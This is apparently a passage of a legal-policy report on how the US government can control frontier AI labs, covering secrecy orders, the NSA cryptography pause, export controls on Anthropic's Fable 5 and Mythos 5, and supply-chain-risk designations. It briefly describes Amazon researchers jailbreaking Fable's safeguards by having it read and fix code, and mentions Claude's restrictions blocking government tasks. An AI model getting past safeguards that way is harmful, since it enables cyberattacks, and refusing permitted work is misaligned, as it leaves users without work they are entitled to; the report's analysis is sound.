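The best-known dispute over the Act concerned cryptography. In the 1970s, university researchers and small companies began publishing in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The same year, Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle applied for one on a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Both applications received secrecy orders in April 1978 at the NSA's request.

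Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew that order in June. Nicolai's group also went to the press, and its order ended in October. NSA director Bobby Ray Inman described the Davida order as a bureaucratic mistake but defended restricting the scrambler. In 1980, a House subcommittee held hearings titled "The Government's Classification of Private Ideas".

Inman then sought an arrangement that did not depend on patents. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a universities' association, recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, which let the NSA see more research early, including work that nobody had tried to patent. Others did not, and academic cryptography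 continued to grow.

### The NSA's request to the AI labs in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described two attacks found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in use. Later findings concerned cryptography that protects the internet, and the labs handled them very differently.

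The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised the New York Times story that revealed the request on 3 December. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, added that Google had also paused. Its anonymous sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every lab had complied.

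In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement did not mention a request or a pause. Officials presented the episode as cooperation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quoted the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, calling cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

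The NSA is considering measures beyond the clearance requirement. According to Geo News, these would give the agency a first look at significant findings and limit what commercial users can do with the models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, or which agency would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. The security expert Christopher Soghoian argued that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

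The pause also has drawbacks for the labs. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Another source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own discoveries if the government classified them.

### Could the NSA have ordered the pause?

The Invention Secrecy Act would not have helped, because neither lab had a reason to patent its findings. A weakness in a cipher is a mathematical discovery, which patent law generally does not protect, and few customers would openly buy a licence to break encryption. The labs reported their findings voluntarily in 2026, but the Act gave the NSA no power over those findings because the labs had not applied for patents, as the inventors had in 1978.

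18 U.S.C. 798, a section of the federal criminal code, might have given the NSA more leverage. It punishes the disclosure of classified information about any code or cryptographic system of the United States or a foreign government. Its definition of classified information covers anything an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds, and does not mention who owns it. Federal agencies use many of the same encryption methods as the public, so the NSA could argue that the section covers information about a weakness in one of them.

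The labs could reply that Congress meant the section to protect the government's own secrets, and that an agency cannot use it to classify information that the president's executive order does not cover. A court would probably hesitate to let officials make it a crime to discuss a private mathematical discovery. Even if the NSA won, the section would restrict what the labs did with their findings but would not clearly stop them from looking for more.

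| Law | What it might have added to the request | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | A ban on disclosing the findings | No patent application |
| Executive Order 13526 | Clearances for people handling the findings | The findings belong to the labs |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | A duty to report findings | It covers information, not a halt to research |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | A directive not to use computing facilities for this work | The work does not compete with an unmet defence need |
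| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Criminal penalties for disclosure | Doubtful for private discoveries |
| Export controls | Limits on sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals | Americans could continue the research |

The NSA therefore probably could not have ordered a complete pause, and needed the labs to agree to one. Some of these laws might have supported parts of the request, particularly the reporting of new findings, but the labs could have challenged the use of any of them in court.

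### The hypothetical lab applies for a patent

The hypothetical lab has kept its weights and training methods as trade secrets, so the Act gives the government no way to meet any of the five demands. Then the lab invents a method that halves the computing power needed for training. Its lawyers expect rivals to discover the method soon, so the lab applies for a patent. USPTO refers the application to the Defense Department, which asks for a secrecy order. The lab has no security agreement with the department, so it receives a general order without a permit.

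About 150 employees already know the method, 45 of them foreign nationals. The order does not require the lab to remove them from the work, but the lab cannot explain the method to anyone else without permission. The lab must tell the 105 Americans about the order and the penalties. USPTO's rules forbid it to tell the 45 foreign nationals and require it to report their names and addresses to the office instead. Since the Act punishes only people who know about an order, those 45 could describe the method to a new employer without committing a crime under the Act. The lab would have to rely on its confidentiality agreements to stop them.

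The order meets the demand to keep research secret, but only for this method. The lab must reasonably protect documents that describe the method, and it may need to show that new recipients have clearances before it can get permission to tell them about it. But the order doesn't require the lab to move the 2-terabyte weights file or remove access for any of the 400 engineers who have it, and the lab can keep selling a model trained with the secret method.

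The order also does not stop a rival that discovers the method independently from publishing it without seeking a patent. If the rival does apply for a patent, the same order covers its application.

The lab can claim compensation once the USPTO finds the method patentable. If the Defense Department values the lab's loss at $40 million and the two sides can't agree on a settlement, the department can pay up to $30 million, and the lab can sue for more. The lab also tells its lawyers to stop applying for patents on training methods, so the government can't use the Act on any more of them.

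## Export controls: the power used in June 2026

Export controls can apply to private technology even if its owner has never sought a patent or signed a government contract. They are also the basis of the only formal order known to have forced an American lab to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and within hours the company shut both down for everyone. The order restricted who could use the models but did not make their weights harder to steal.

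### Licences, deemed exports and is-informed letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports of goods, software and technology, mainly through the Commerce Department. BIS, the Commerce bureau that surveys industry under the Defense Production Act, also administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover sending an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, and passing it to a new user within a foreign country. Most items need no licence. BIS can require one in several ways:

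- It can put an item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and its own licence requirements.
- It can require a licence for particular users or uses, such as foreign military intelligence, even if the item is not on the list.
- It can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction.

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It does not publish them but often follows them with a public rule.

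Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. The regulations treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons. These exclusions cover most of the workers whom immigration law protects from discrimination by citizenship status, so a lab that follows an export order is less likely to face discrimination claims from its staff.

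The regulations do not cover published technology, meaning technology available to anyone who wants it. The penalties are far heavier than those in the Defense Production Act. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (BIS, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created classification number 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. The threshold would also rise as published models improved, so that BIS would not control a model weaker than one people could already download.

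The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any other country. BIS would presume against granting one to a recipient headquartered outside the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those 19 countries could use an exception to store weights in most other countries without a licence, but only at sites that met security conditions:

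- The site had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data.
- The operator had to give weights and proprietary training techniques the highest confidentiality rating.
- An accredited outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year.
- The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

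BIS also borrowed from the facility clearance system. Companies that wanted advance approval for overseas data centres had to pass a foreign-ownership review based on the manual for cleared contractors.

These are the most detailed security requirements for model weights that any export rule has contained, but they fall well short of SL5, which calls for a completely isolated network. The storage conditions applied only abroad, so a lab that kept its weights in the United States did not have to meet them.

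The rule would not have removed the hypothetical lab's foreign staff either, because BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the 19 countries. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden White House, said officials had generally exempted deemed exports from their controls on emerging technology because they worried about the effect on American business.

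Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found in May 2026 that Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed to rescind it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. Many lawyers have nonetheless described it as rescinded since the announcement, including in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law firm Pillsbury observes that companies must decide for themselves how much risk to take by not complying.

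Commerce could therefore have revived its control on weights in June 2026 by announcing that it would enforce the rule again. But the administration wanted to stop foreign customers from using Anthropic's models, and the control on weights would not have done that.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of it.

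At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, after tense calls between officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export or deemed export of the models, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

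The order covered every foreign national in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every user. Its older models stayed online.

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that organisations on an attached list could use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the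 letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company had also promised officials earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about jailbreaks and joint research. None of its published commitments concerned protecting weights from theft.

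### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration presented the order as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) draws this account mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that a senior White House official told Politico the government had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

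Anthropic said the technique mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities. After two weeks of tests, the company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

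Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government published no technical evidence against them. The two accounts also partly address different questions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it gives adversaries something new and controlling it because it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's tests answer the first concern. An official with the second concern would not be reassured that other models could do the same, but would have to explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic's.

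Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. If the report was true, that access would have given Commerce a much better reason to cite a rule on foreign military intelligence than a jailbreak Amazon found.

In an open letter, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting, and the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call for countries that depend on foreign technology.

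The order also looked selective. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk months before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the department had been right to drop the company.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, Commerce can set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under 15 CFR 744.22(b), BIS can require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

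Both fit the order badly. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. The models were released on Tuesday and the order came on Friday, which left hardly any time for that process. The members also asked for the facts behind the finding on military intelligence.

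Mayer Brown considers that finding defensible because the models can reportedly attack computer systems, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. The government could answer that only a worldwide rule would work, because a Chinese agent can pose as a Canadian customer. That argument is weaker for Anthropic's Canadian engineers, because the company already knew who they were.

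### Weights, outputs and remote access

Whether the order was lawful also depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein separates three possibilities.

| Target | What the government would treat as the export | Who would lose access | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file abroad or giving a foreign engineer access to it | Foreign staff who work on the file | Strong |
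| Outputs | Giving a foreign user an answer that contains controlled technology | Users who ask for such answers | Plausible for particular answers |
| Remote access | Letting a foreign user send prompts to the model | All foreign users, and everyone else if the lab cannot check nationality | Weak |

The export rules apply most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. Copying them to a server in another country is an ordinary export, and giving a foreign engineer access to them in San Francisco is probably a deemed export. BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, and a court would probably accept that. A lab could still object that deemed exports do not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run but people can barely read, and that weights resemble object code more than source code.

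Outputs are harder to control as a category. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and they already control some software for breaking into computers. If a model gives a foreign user instructions for building such software, the lab has plainly released them to that user. The government would still have to specify which answers it means and which controlled items they help to build. Lutnick specified neither and named only the models, most of whose answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. A lab whose filters reliably block the dangerous answers could also argue that it never releases them.

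Remote access fits the export regulations least well, because a deemed export requires a release, which normally means that the recipient learns something about the technology. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also treated access to software in the cloud as a service rather than an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Even the 2025 rule let approved overseas data centres offer customers access to AI models.

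Commerce's best answer is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also imitates a model without copying its weights. If distillation were the real concern, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to limit the number of questions from each user.

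If answering a prompt releases the model, as the government's theory holds, then Anthropic had released Fable to anyone who wanted to use it. The company could therefore argue that Fable was published and outside the regulations. That argument would not work for Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the Legion lawsuit

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that the bill would let it regulate and license remote access. The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they could not buy, but its wording also covers software and technology.

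The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The commerce secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The person does not have to be abroad. If the hypothetical lab's servers are in Virginia, a foreign engineer in its San Francisco office would be using them remotely. The bill would therefore give an order like Lutnick's a much firmer legal basis, for employees as well as customers.

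A lab could cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power. When the Senate version appeared in December 2025, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, said the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access. The government could reply that the sponsors only wanted to clarify the law, and courts tend to give little weight to a bill that has not passed. BIS's own opinions are better evidence for the lab. On 25 June, during the shutdown, the advocacy group FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

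By then Legion LegalTech had sued the government over the order. The American company, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, filed the suit in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act and the emergency powers law and interfered with Legion's contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

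Commerce lifted the order a week later, while *Legion LegalTech v. United States* was still pending. That gave Legion most of what it had asked for, and courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, as happened to the Damnjanovics after the Air Force dropped its secrecy order. The court appears not to have ruled on the merits. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, complied and negotiated instead of challenging the order in court.

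### Emergency economic powers

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This power is better suited to restricting remote access than export law is, because it covers dealings with foreigners and does not depend on the release of technology. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

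However, the Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information or "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Legion argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials too.

That argument may not be equally strong for a model's weights and its answers. The Treasury reads the exception as protecting material that already exists, such as a finished book or film. A weights file exists before anyone asks for it, but an answer does not. But Congress excluded some information under national security export controls from the exception. If BIS enforced its 2025 listing of model weights, the government could argue that the file had lost any protection.

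An existing emergency order on information technology, which President Trump issued in 2019, would not help much because it deals with imports. It was meant to keep equipment and services from foreign adversaries out of American networks. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. It concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

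IEEPA has the same basic gap as export law when applied to a lab's own security. If an American company keeps its weights in the United States and only Americans handle them, there may be no foreign interest to regulate. A foreign shareholder's stake might count as one, but the government would then be using a sanctions law to control how an American company runs its own computers.

### Security as a condition of a licence

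Export law could still improve security indirectly, because BIS can attach conditions to a licence and punish a company that breaks them. Suppose a lab wants a French engineer to keep working on its weights. BIS could grant the licence on condition that the lab logs each time the engineer opens the weights file, blocks copying to other machines, stores the file at an approved site and screens the engineer for ties to foreign governments. The 2025 rule already sets out storage conditions, which BIS would only need to apply to a site in the United States.

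A lab can avoid such conditions by not applying for the licence, so they work best on a lab that needs its foreign staff or customers. BIS would also find some conditions easier to justify than others. Logging the French engineer's access relates directly to the risk that the engineer will pass on the weights. Background checks for every American colleague have much less to do with that risk, and the lab could call them an attempt to regulate its whole business through one employee's licence.

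The regulations already encourage companies to encrypt controlled technology. A company that encrypts the data end to end and keeps the keys from others can store it in most foreign countries without a licence, because BIS does not treat that as an export. This helps a lab that wants a backup abroad, but it is less useful for running a model there, since the computers ordinarily have to decrypt the weights first.

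The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the June order, arguing that export controls work only where inspectors can track physical goods. It also noted that an American could ask Fable a question and forward the answer to a foreigner. That is a serious problem for controls on remote access but less serious for weights. A lab knows which servers hold the weights, can record who opens them, and already has its employees' citizenship on file. It could enforce a ban on foreign access to the weights without shutting down its service.

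Export law does not restrict model weights while they stay in the United States and only US persons handle them. Nothing is being exported, so the lab needs no licence to which BIS could attach conditions. The regulations also set no general standard for protecting technology within the country. If a foreign intelligence service breaks in and copies the weights, that service is the exporter. BIS could punish a lab that knowingly helped, but it would struggle to punish one for weak security.

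### Emil Michael's warning

In October 2026, a senior official said the government could use the power again. Emil Michael is the Defense Department's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, where he is responsible for relations with the labs. In an interview described in The Next Web's *Emil Michael tells The Information export controls can rein in AI labs* (2026), he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of technology. He also said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

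The speed is an advantage for the government, because a facility clearance takes months and a supplier has at least ten working days to answer a rated order. But Michael's description could also help a lab's lawyers. In the 2018 act, Congress stated that the government should use export controls only to the extent necessary for purposes such as limiting other countries' military potential. Making companies cooperate with officials is not one of those purposes. If Commerce sent a lab a letter after a dispute over security at home, the lab could cite the interview as evidence that exports were a pretext.

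### The hypothetical lab and its 900 foreign nationals

If the hypothetical lab refuses to move its weights to a hardened site and Commerce responds with an is-informed letter, the effect depends on what the letter covers.

Suppose the letter covers only the weights. The lab checks its personnel records and finds that 300 of its 900 foreign nationals are permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, so the letter does not apply to them. This group includes 40 of the 120 foreign nationals who have access to the weights. The lab ends access for the other 80 that evening and keeps serving its customers.

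The lab then applies for 80 licences. BIS's regulations set a target of 90 days to resolve an application, although some take longer. Suppose BIS approves 55 engineers, mostly from allied countries, and refuses 25 from China and Russia. The 55 can return if the lab logs their work and prevents them from copying the file. The number of people with access has fallen from 400 to 375, and the government has reviewed only 55 of them. The 280 Americans and 40 others whom the rules do not count as foreign persons can work as before.

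Commerce could instead copy the June order and forbid all foreign access to the model. The lab would have to stop all 600 of its foreign persons from using it, including those who have never accessed the weights. It would also have to shut out its foreign customers, and probably everyone else until it could check their nationality. This would put far more pressure on the lab to accept the government's terms, but it would also give the lab its best legal arguments, because Commerce would be relying on the weakest theory of what counts as an export.

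| Demand | Control on the weights | Possible licence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Report on security | Records of exports and information in licence applications | Access logs and outside audits |
| House the weights in a hardened site | No, if they stay in the United States | Yes, if the lab needs the licence |
| Vet staff | Government review of foreign applicants only | Screening of licensed staff, and arguably their colleagues |
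| Bar foreign nationals | Yes, except permanent residents and others outside the definition | Limited access for those with licences |
| Keep research secret | No sharing of controlled, unpublished methods with foreign persons | Stricter handling of those methods |

BIS might offer to license all 55 engineers on the condition that the lab moves the whole 2-terabyte file to a hardened site. The lab would then compare the cost of the move with the cost of doing without the engineers. If it gives the engineers other work, it can leave the file where it is.

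Export law gives the government less control over publication. If the lab published a training method for anyone to read, the regulations would ordinarily not cover it, and the lab could discuss it freely with all 900 foreign nationals. The government might argue that posting a controlled method online is itself an unlicensed export, but trying to stop publication on that ground would raise the constitutional objections to prior restraint.

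## Agreements reached under pressure

Export law gives the government little control over weights that stay in the United States and are held only by Americans. Officials can still ask a lab to protect those weights, and they need no statute to do so. A lab that agrees can take steps the government could rarely order, such as moving its weights to a guarded site or screening its American engineers.

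Labs have practical reasons to agree. Intelligence agencies know which foreign hackers are trying to break in, and *After Mythos*, a policy plan from the think tank IAPS, describes most frontier companies as vulnerable. Government work also brings in money. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million.

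A lab may also fear what officials will do if it refuses. When the NSA asked labs to pause cryptography research, the labs already knew from the June export order that the government could force a model offline within hours.

### The June 2026 order and memorandum

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified testing of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the NSA decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

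The review section addresses theft in only one phrase, which makes the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection". A lab could cite this phrase to insist that agencies guard whatever it gives them, but the phrase does not require the lab to guard its own copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

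Three days later, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which comes closer to the five demands. Section 4(c) gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, security research, and better physical and cyber protection for data centres.

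| Provision | Weight security | Testing or release |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409: classified benchmarks | No | Decides which models qualify for review |
| Order 14409: early government access | Protects what the government receives | Up to 30 days of access |
| Order 14409: choice of trusted partners | No | Influences who gets a model first |
| NSPM-11: partnerships with willing companies | Help with vetting, data centres and defence against hackers | Joint attack exercises |
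| NSPM-11: secure computing facilities | Could provide a hardened site | Includes a range for testing AI |

The memorandum does not set a security standard for labs or give agencies a new power to investigate private employees. It lets agencies build the computing facilities only if money is available. A classified annex, due in early September, might contain more.

Trump paired the offer of help with a threat. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this section as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An official could try to apply the section to a lab with repeated security failures, because the policies also call for rigorous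 security. But those policies concern the AI that agencies use, so a lab could argue that they do not cover the rest of its business.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the model-review framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the details.

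Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes cooperation before a model's release and reports a statement that the framework does not restrict open models already released. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The terms reported so far concern testing and release, so there is no public evidence that participating labs must store their weights in any particular way.

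In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. A formal licensing rule would normally make coverage and access public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes the framework as de facto licensing and calls it voluntary in name only.

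The critics' best evidence is how the administration treated particular models. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that this and the withdrawal of Fable showed that the order was an involuntary approval system. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based".

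The administration describes its policy as collaboration. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity, and the order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute.

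Both descriptions are partly right. A lab doesn't need a licence to release a model, but if it ignores officials' objections, it risks an export order the same day. In the known cases, officials objected to what a model could do and who could use it, not to how its weights were stored.

### The supply-chain-risk laws

The government can also threaten to exclude a lab from its supply chain. Congress has passed two laws that allow such exclusions. It passed the first in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The second, passed in 2018, covers federal agencies generally.

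| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | Not required beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond, which can come later in an urgent case |
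| Notice to Congress | Required, with reasons | Required |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws let officials refuse to buy from a company and stop contractors from using it as a subcontractor on the protected systems, but neither lets them order the company to improve its security.

### Anthropic's designation and the two court rulings

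On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael. The next morning, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

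Government lawyers later accepted a much narrower ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used both laws. Rita Lin, a judge in California, temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and an appeal of that order went to the Ninth Circuit (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026). On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misused the statute.

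Lin's ruling relied partly on technical evidence. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested mainly on distrust of the company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

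The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided 2–1 on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, and that this did not violate the First Amendment. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company met the definition of a supply-chain risk.

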